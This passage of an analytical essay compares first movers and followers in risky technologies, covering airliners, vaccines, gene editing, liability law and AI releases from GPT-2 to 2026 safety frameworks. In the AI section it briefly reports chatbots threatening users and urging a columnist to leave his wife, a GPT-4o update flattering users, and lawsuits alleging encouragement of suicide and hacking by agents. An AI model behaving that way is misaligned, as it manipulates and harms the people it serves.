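A government investigation that summer found weaknesses in the production and testing standards but did not single out a breach of the rules by Cutter. A jury later found that the company had not been negligent. That verdict seems too lenient given the record of failed batches, but it reflects how little the rules required. Cutter probably underestimated a danger it had good reason to investigate, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness.

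### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that HIV normally needs to enter cells. The children's fathers had HIV, but doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the editing offered the babies little benefit.

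The dangers were well known. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place or edit only some of an embryo's cells, and a child may pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Several American scientists He confided in also warned him against it.

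Other laboratories had much of the skill needed to create gene-edited babies but stopped short of a pregnancy. Chinese researchers had edited human embryos in 2015, choosing ones that could not develop into babies, and a team in Oregon had edited viable embryos in 2017 but did not implant them. He Jiankui went ahead even though tests on the embryos had shown that the edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV, and that one twin would still have a working copy of the gene.

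Chinese investigators reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged ethical approval and deliberately avoided supervision in pursuit of fame and profit. That December a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Nobody has publicly reported that the gene editing made the children ill, but some effects might not appear for decades.

This is the clearest match for the claim that the least careful developer goes first. It also resembles the unilateralist's curse, because one person acted where many others had held back, and He Jiankui said he believed he was helping families. But he had been told about the danger and hid his work from people who might have stopped it, so honest misjudgment doesn't explain his conduct. He may not have been the only scientist willing to go ahead. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced plans to implant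 edited embryos, though he said he would seek official approval first.

### Comparing the five cases

| Technology | Developer that did harm or took the risk | First or follower? | Did it disregard a known risk? | Who was harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet airliners | De Havilland | First | Not at the launch, but arguably officials did when flights resumed | 56 passengers and crew killed |
| Short-haul jets | Boeing | Follower | Yes, as a company | 346 passengers and crew killed |
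| Self-driving cars | Uber and Cruise | Both behind Waymo, though Uber carried the public earlier | Probably at Uber, less clear at Cruise | One pedestrian killed and one badly injured |
| Polio vaccine | Cutter | Level with four others | It knew of failed batches but trusted its tests | About 200 people paralysed and ten killed |
| Gene-edited babies | He Jiankui | First | Yes | Three children exposed to unknown risks |

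Only the gene-editing case fully fits the popular claim. The Comet's maker went first and took more care than the rules required. Boeing was a follower. Uber was behind its competitors and rushed its cars onto public roads, much like the developers in Stafford and colleagues' model that take risks because they are behind.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often first movers are reckless, because they aren't a random sample. Each is famous because something went wrong or somebody broke a taboo. Suppose that 20 out of 100 launches are careless, and that disaster follows a quarter of the careless launches and one in 40 of the careful ones. Careless launches will then lead to five disasters and careful ones to two. A historian who studies only those seven disasters will find carelessness in 71% of them, although only 20% of all launches were careless.

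The records also cover failures more thoroughly than successes. The committee that investigated the 737 MAX obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Nobody searched Airbus's files on the A320neo that way, because nothing prompted a search. Airbus may have been more careful, or it may have ignored warnings about faults that never caused a crash. The same uncertainty applies to the vaccine companies whose products did no harm.

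A fairer study would list launches before anyone knew how they turned out, such as every new type of airliner certified over several decades. Researchers would then need test records and internal warnings for the uneventful launches as well as the disastrous ones. Companies rarely publish such records, and investigators can seldom force them to unless somebody has been hurt.

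## Who paid when early deployment did harm

A jury cleared Cutter Laboratories of negligence over its polio vaccine but still ordered the company to pay damages, reasoning that anyone who sells a vaccine implicitly promises that it is safe. When no court orders payment, the victims bear the cost.

Early deployment can harm users, who get something in return for the risk and can refuse it if they know about it, or bystanders, who get nothing and have no say. Cutter's vaccine hurt both, though the parents who chose it were willing users only in a weak sense, because they didn't know about the failed batches. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces give companies some reason to protect their own customers, but much less reason to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders.

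### A company cannot lose more than it owns

A court can order full compensation, but it can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof". Limited liability usually protects its shareholders' personal wealth from the company's debts. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how being judgment proof affects a company's choices before any accident.

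Suppose a company with assets of $100 million sells a product that has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. A precaution costing $20 million would cut the chance to 5% and the expected harm by $50 million, so society should want the company to take it. But the company can lose only its $100 million, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $5 million, and it declines to spend the $20 million.

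A company that understood these figures would be knowingly leaving a large risk with other people to save itself a smaller sum, which fits the definition of recklessness. An equally selfish company with more to lose would take the precaution. The legal rule also matters, because a company pays for any accident it causes under strict liability, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it skipped a precaution it ought to have taken. Taking the precaution therefore removes its liability under a negligence rule.

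| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Takes the $20 million precaution? | Expected saving under a negligence rule | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | No | $10 million | No |
| $300 million | $15 million | No | $30 million | Yes |
| $500 million | $25 million | Yes | $50 million | Yes |

The negligence rule makes more companies careful, but it does less to stop a launch that should never happen. Suppose the product would earn $60 million and is worth no more to customers than they pay for it. Even with the precaution, it would cost society $70 million, with $20 million in safety spending and $50 million in expected harm. A rich company would still take the precaution and launch, because it would keep $40 million and owe its victims nothing. The company with $100 million would launch without the precaution under either rule.

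Insurance could solve the problem, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, nine-tenths of this company's premium would pay for harm it would otherwise never have to pay for. The law could require it to buy full cover. If the insurer could check for the precaution, taking it would cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million, so the company would have reason to spend $20 million on it. But with full cover the product would no longer make a profit, so the company would not launch it.

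A precaution would save the company nothing if the insurer couldn't check that the company had taken it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion more generally, and adds that such rules can also keep out some companies that have few assets but ought to be in the market. Compulsory insurance probably works better on followers than on first movers, because by the time a follower applies for cover, an insurer can learn from the first mover's accidents which precautions to look for.

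### Whether companies take advantage

A company can also have a firm with very little money do its dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 1999) recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid. But a federal court initially fined Allied about $13 million for its own discharges.

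In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that make people ill long after exposure, which gives a small company time to close before the claims arrive. They found that the rate at which small companies entered risky industries changed substantially between 1967 and 1980, while American liability law was also changing. They suggested that larger companies were spinning off hazardous work to protect their assets.

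Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, offered an innocent explanation for a rise in the number of small companies. Even if every company can pay in full, greater liability may make large-scale production expensive. Existing companies then shrink and leave room for new ones. In Hamilton's model this is the best outcome for society, so the rise doesn't prove that anyone is dodging lawsuits.

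Studies disagree about how often companies pass risky work to smaller ones. Alberini and Austin examined toxic spills in US states from 1987 to 1995 and at first thought the practice was widespread. The abstract of a later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, is more cautious. It says that small companies may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous. It also reports that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that oil companies contracted out less work after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability. One possible reason is that a contractor with nothing to lose may be careless and so create more liability for the company that hired it.

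Changes in the law provide better evidence because researchers can compare the companies affected by a change with others. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage they couldn't afford to pay for. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small drillers' environmental records improved substantially afterward. According to *Risky business* (2019), a summary by the American Economic Association, large drillers' violations of water-protection rules hardly changed, while the small drillers with the worst records left the market.

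*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examines the reverse situation, in which a Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Those subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution controls.

None of this research compares first movers with followers. It does suggest that a start-up with few assets will take too little care, whether or not it goes first. That would make first movers more reckless only if they tended to be poor, but Stern found that among makers of high-risk medical devices, pioneers were less likely to be short of money. Alberini and Austin also cite earlier theoretical work showing that when the size of the damage is uncertain, richer companies aren't necessarily safer.

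### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In 1923 General Motors began selling petrol containing tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and others died elsewhere. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 but resumed them the next year after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban.

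Most of the harm from leaded petrol fell on people who breathed the exhaust, whether or not they owned a car. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that the lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or two to three points each. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil set up to sell the additive, never paid compensation for anything close to this loss. A child who has lost a few IQ points can't prove it, let alone show whose petrol caused it. Rivals that entered the market after Ethyl's patent expired in the 1940s didn't pay for it either, so followers bore no more of the harm than the first mover did.

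Asbestos diseases are easier to prove, but they can take decades to appear. Johns-Manville was one of the first American companies to sell asbestos insulation, and became the largest. Its executives knew by the 1930s that the dust was dangerous, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) describes how the company postponed its liability and sometimes escaped it, but defends the bankruptcy, which kept some money for people who had not yet fallen ill. The trust that took over the claims has had far too little money to pay them in full. Since the mid-1990s, it has generally paid between 5% and 10% of what it judged each claim to be worth.

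Followers and minor participants bore more of the cost of asbestos claims as the main producers failed. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that by the end of 2002 about 730,000 Americans had filed claims against more than 8,400 companies. The companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion, and claimants received about 42% of that after legal costs. Many of the later defendants had never made asbestos and had only used it in their products or buildings. Some paid more than their share of the blame warranted because they still had money.

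Corporate structure protected other companies. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2015) examines Cape Industries, a leading British asbestos manufacturer that sold to the United States through subsidiaries. American claimants asked the English courts to hold the parent company responsible, but the Court of Appeal refused in 1990.

### Thalidomide and nuclear power

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched the sedative thalidomide in 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The babies had no choice, and their mothers, who took the drug willingly, were given no warning.

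In 1970 Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks to the German victims of thalidomide, and a law then barred further claims against it. The money ran out in 1997, and German taxpayers have paid most of the victims' pensions since. Distillers, which began selling the drug in Britain under licence in 1958, agreed in 1973 to pay about £20 million for roughly 400 children. At the exchange rates of the time, this was several times as much per child as Grünenthal had paid. Although no court had found the follower more to blame, it paid more, largely because a newspaper campaign and its own shareholders put pressure on it.

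Nuclear power is unusual because the US government decided before any serious accident who would pay for one. In the 1950s, insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor, far less than a bad accident might cost, and companies were unwilling to build without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy that cover, promised up to $500 million of government money on top, and capped total claims at the sum of the two. The first operators therefore left most of the risk with taxpayers and, if total losses exceeded the cap, with the people harmed.

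In 1975, Congress changed the arrangement so that a pool funded by the operators would gradually replace the government's money. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large American reactor must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Later operators therefore bear more of the risk than the pioneers originally did, and because this includes the risk of an accident at someone else's reactor, they have a reason to monitor one another.

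The American insurance pool for nuclear accidents has never faced a very large one. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, or about $70 billion, which is more than four times the American liability limit. Japanese law set no limit on what the operator, Tepco, had to pay, but Tepco couldn't afford it and needed financial support from the government.

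### Benefits that pioneers give away

First movers also produce benefits they aren't paid for. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. Rivals benefit too. Every later manufacturer of jet airliners could read the Comet inquiry's findings on metal fatigue.

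A launch can therefore help or harm everyone else overall. Suppose it would earn the pioneer 10, give rivals and customers benefits worth 30, and do expected harm of 20 to bystanders. Society would gain 20, but a pioneer that has to pay for all the harm and keeps none of the wider benefits expects to lose 10, so it doesn't launch. If the expected harm is 60, society loses 20, but a pioneer that pays for none of it still launches.

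These benefits do little to justify skipping a precaution. If de Havilland had found the Comet's fatigue cracks in a water tank test, its rivals would have learned just as much about fatigue and the passengers would have lived.

People who worry about losing such benefits often warn of false alarms, in which governments restrict something harmless. The European Environment Agency addressed this concern in *Late lessons from early warnings*, two reviews (2001 and 2013) of hazards that governments were slow to deal with, including asbestos and leaded petrol. In the second, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged only four to be real false alarms. These were the warnings about swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a fungal disease of maize.

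The finding counts against the critics' lists, since many of the other cases involved real risks or unsettled scientific questions. But it can't show that 95% of warnings are right, because the 88 cases came from people complaining about excessive caution, not from a random sample of warnings. The count also misses products that a warning kept off the market for good, because no one could learn from their use that they were harmless.

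### What AI companies could pay

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Florida had already sued in June and that the company also faces dozens of private lawsuits. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement to commit suicide. They also allege harm to bystanders, including people whom users attacked and companies that OpenAI's AI agents hacked.

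The states call OpenAI's conduct reckless, arguing that it could have foreseen these harms and that it misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for teenagers, who spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). We can learn little from an average about the few who may be in danger. But the states' case may be out of date, since Fortune notes that all the incidents may have happened before OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August.

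*OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Penalties usually go to the state, so they could make OpenAI more careful without compensating anyone it hurt.

It isn't clear that OpenAI is in court because it went first. The states stress that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, and they may have chosen the largest target. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, although Facebook came after social networks such as Friendster and MySpace. Later chatbot companies still have the advantage that they can study the complaints against OpenAI and fix the same faults before anyone sues them.

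Anthropic released its chatbot after OpenAI but still faced a large bill. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The writers in that case were bystanders who hadn't agreed to let Anthropic use their books. They could show which books it had copied, whereas people who breathed leaded exhaust had no such proof.

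Businesses that use AI may have less insurance than they think. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). If a firm's AI tool gives a customer ruinous advice, the firm may have to pay for the damage itself, and if it can't, the customer bears the loss.

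Insurers that exclude AI from their policies don't necessarily think it is especially dangerous, since they also avoid risks they don't know how to price. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that the government should help build an AI insurance market, mainly because he thinks better cover would encourage more businesses to use AI.

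Developers face a larger insurance gap. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that a catastrophe could cause losses that insurers lack the capacity or expertise to cover, and that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

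*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Companies list even remote dangers to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the length of the list is little evidence of how likely any of them is. But a company that has warned its investors of a danger can hardly claim later that it didn't know about it.

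A developer could pay for only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. As a rough illustration, suppose an AI model from a developer worth $1 trillion helped someone start an equally costly pandemic. The developer could pay for at most a sixteenth of the harm. A precaution that cut the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $80 billion to society but only $5 billion to the developer.

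Even $5 billion is probably too high. Much of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and those expectations would collapse after such a disaster, leaving less money for the victims. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The company's managers would still want to avoid that to protect their own lives, but that incentive is separate from liability.

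Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers. (He works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund the research.) Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, as nuclear operators do, and would want the insurer to inspect those rivals and charge careless ones more. Unlike a court, the insurer could also act before an accident. But it couldn't lose more than it owned either. It would have no financial reason to charge for harm beyond the limit of its cover, and most of the loss in a $16 trillion disaster would still fall on the public.

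## AI releases from 2019 to early 2026

No AI developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the care it takes before a release matters a great deal. OpenAI publicly emphasized its caution in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released only a much smaller version.

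### GPT-2 in four stages

According to MIT Technology Review, the first public version of GPT-2 was 8% of the full model's size and the second was about a quarter. OpenAI released a half-size version in August and the full model in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI used the nine months between the first and last releases to study possible harms, partly with outside researchers.

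*How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that the partners found GPT-2's writing could be as credible as articles in *The New York Times*. By August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the smaller versions, but it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Some of them also chose a staged release.

While OpenAI, the leader, held back the full-size version of GPT-2, a follower became the first to deploy the technology at that size. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size copy, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They argued that other people could copy the model too, and that having it would help researchers detect machine-written text.

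Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research can't continue sustainably unless developers consider how people will misuse their models. OpenAI could not have known in February what the smaller versions would show, so the lack of known misuse doesn't prove the critics right. The delay also cost OpenAI little money, since it had no GPT-2 product to sell.

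Releasing a model in stages works only if the developer can keep the unreleased parts from leaking. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but did not release a public demo, citing problems with safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, and by late 2022 people outside the company could try it only in a restricted app.

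Two of the engineers behind these chatbots, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted Google to release them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives had refused, partly because of concerns about safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021, founded Character.AI, and released their own chatbot to the public in September 2022. Families of teenagers who had harmed themselves later sued the company.

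This looks like the unilateralist's curse within one company. The people who thought most highly of the technology left and released a version of it elsewhere, so Google's refusal delayed a public chatbot less than it might have. The refusal was also expensive, since Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and bring the founders back.

Google's restraint was partly self-interested. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. That is still a reason for care, but only for companies that have a reputation to protect.

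Anthropic also waited, though it had less to lose. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It released Claude in March 2023 because, it said, the gap between its model and those already available to the public had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, though its revenue has since overtaken OpenAI's.

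### Whether ChatGPT's release was reckless

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *The New York Times* reported that managers had told staff in mid-November to prepare a chatbot, and that it was ready 13 days later. Some executives feared that a rival would release one first. According to *The Atlantic*, they had heard rumours about Anthropic's chatbot. Both reports rely on unnamed insiders, but if they are right, a model that Anthropic was holding back helped to start the rush. That would be an example of the fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model.

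OpenAI's thirteen days of preparation for ChatGPT were less reckless than they sound. It built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, and developers had been using models from that family for months. It had already trained the much stronger GPT-4 but kept it back for further testing. Choosing the weaker version was a form of care, as it is in Stafford and colleagues' model.

OpenAI also disclosed the main faults it knew about, warning in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers or followed harmful instructions. Neither problem was new, and a user who doubted an answer could usually check it.

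OpenAI's precautions for vulnerable users were much weaker. People have been growing attached to chatbots since the 1960s, and in June 2022 a Google engineer had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, so OpenAI had reason to expect that some users would take ChatGPT for more than a program. Yet OpenAI did not check users' ages. Italy's data protection authority objected to the lack of age checks, among other things, in March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

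"Reckless" seems too strong a word for the launch of ChatGPT, given what was known in November 2022. The launch added little to the danger that similar models already posed, and OpenAI did not expect the enormous audience that made small risks matter. Neglecting children's safety was closer to negligence than to recklessness. The effect on competitors is the hardest risk to excuse, because OpenAI had warned in its 2018 charter of a race that left no time for safety precautions. But the company thought it was releasing a modest research preview, and what followed surprised even its employees.

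### The hurried answers

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Within days it had threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The company explained that long sessions could confuse the chatbot and said it had not fully foreseen people chatting for entertainment.

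In November 2022, before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support site that a test version of the chatbot was rude, though it isn't clear that anyone responsible for the launch saw the complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had run tests in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied using OpenAI's new model in those tests, then acknowledged that some had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them first.

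Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Bing's launch and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried it beforehand had received dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. One wrote in February that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. *The New York Times* reported that two reviewers had also advised against a release, and that the head of their team had altered their report. She said that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes in the report and added risks they had missed.

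On this evidence, the followers were less careful than OpenAI was. Microsoft deployed a stronger and less familiar model, and Google went ahead despite specific written objections. In an early 2023 email, a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

There are reasons to soften that judgment. Google and Microsoft both began with waiting lists, whereas anyone in a supported country could sign up for ChatGPT immediately. Reporters also obtained more internal complaints from them than from OpenAI, a much smaller company, where a similar search might have found similar warnings. Neither chatbot is known to have seriously injured anyone in those first weeks.

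Google's reversal is more informative than a comparison between companies, because the company's leadership stayed much the same. Google kept its chatbots from the general public for three years, then released one less than four months after ChatGPT. Its technology had improved, but the dangerous advice suggests that Google had not solved the problems it once gave as reasons to wait. This is stronger evidence that competition makes everyone hurry than that some managers are reckless.

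### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and improving it, with help from over 50 outside experts. It also asked forecasters how the launch might affect the AI race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the pressure on rivals to hurry. OpenAI did not wait, and released the model under the name GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude. Bing's users had already been talking to an early version of the model for five weeks.

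That was still far longer than the test periods described in later reports. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into about a week, and that staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* spoke to eight people who had tested OpenAI's models as employees or outsiders. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports their account that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a new model, o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change reckless and said this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received an earlier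 version of GPT-4.5 only one week before the model's release in February 2025.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating its tests. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. A small change to a familiar model needs less testing than a large advance like GPT-4, so comparing the number of days spent on testing exaggerates the loss of care.

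But some problems take time to find. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) repeats the *Financial Times* report's claim that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. As a rough illustration, suppose testers take two months on average to find a problem, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only an 11% chance within a week. If automation made the search ten times as fast, the chance of finding it within a week would rise to about 68%.

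Automation also helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought to test for. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it so eager to please that it praised foolish ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that automated tests and user trials had looked good, but some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and that going ahead anyway was the wrong decision. The testers' warning was vague, so overruling it looks more like poor judgment than recklessness, but more time might have clarified it.

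The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for instance on biological data, but had done this only for older and weaker models. Some tests used unfinished versions of models, called "checkpoints". A former employee called that bad practice, while OpenAI said they were almost identical to the finished models.

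Rivals seem to have influenced OpenAI's pace. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI had a long lead when it spent six months testing GPT-4, but its lead was much shorter when it hurried in 2025. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader will hurry as its lead shrinks, though OpenAI may also have hurried because it had become a larger business with more customers to please.

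### Models that arrived before their safety reports

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, free for anyone to use. It had not published a system card (or model card), which is a company's report on a model's abilities, tests and known risks. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a Google executive explained on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental". PauseAI campaigns to halt advanced AI development, but Google gave this explanation publicly.

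Critics said the omission broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul (Fortune, 2025). Google published a model card about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager". In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Google DeepMind replied in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But Google told *TIME* that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

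OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o almost three months after the launch. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). xAI, a later entrant, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks afterwards. Before the card appeared, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI, and one at Anthropic called the launch reckless.

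A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests, since the company may have finished them and been slow to write them up. But outsiders can't tell which happened until the report appears, and by then people are already exposed to whatever the company missed. Calling a release experimental is an especially weak excuse when anyone can use the product, because the label doesn't reduce the danger.

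These lapses did not clearly depend on who was ahead. Google was catching up with OpenAI and had just overtaken it on several measures, OpenAI was defending its lead, and xAI was a newcomer. OpenAI, the first mover in chatbots, was not consistently the most or the least careful company either. It released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, prepared ChatGPT in two weeks, tested GPT-4 for half a year, and later gave some testers only days. A company's past caution is therefore a poor guide to its next launch if its competitors have moved closer.

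### Promises that depend on rivals

By 2025 some companies' safety frameworks, the published rules on which safeguards a model needs, took competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers models that could help cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

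OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". In ordinary decisions too, OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already create when they judge whether its safeguards are good enough, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

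The argument for this provision is that one company's safeguards achieve little once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If a terrorist can get the same instructions from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal mainly inconveniences honest biologists. This argument works when one model can substitute for another, but it works badly for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because a second uncontrolled AI adds to the danger from the first.

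Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus said the provision showed that none of OpenAI's safety promises were permanent. OpenAI's conditions partly address this complaint, because under them the company could not quietly match a careless rival. But staying slightly safer than the least careful company is a low standard if that company is very careless.

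The condition about overall risk can also fail when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 2% chance of disaster, and ten other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each could say it had barely changed the total risk, but together they would have doubled it to 4%.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, instead separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

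The new policy still includes promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
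| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It is level with a competitor that has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

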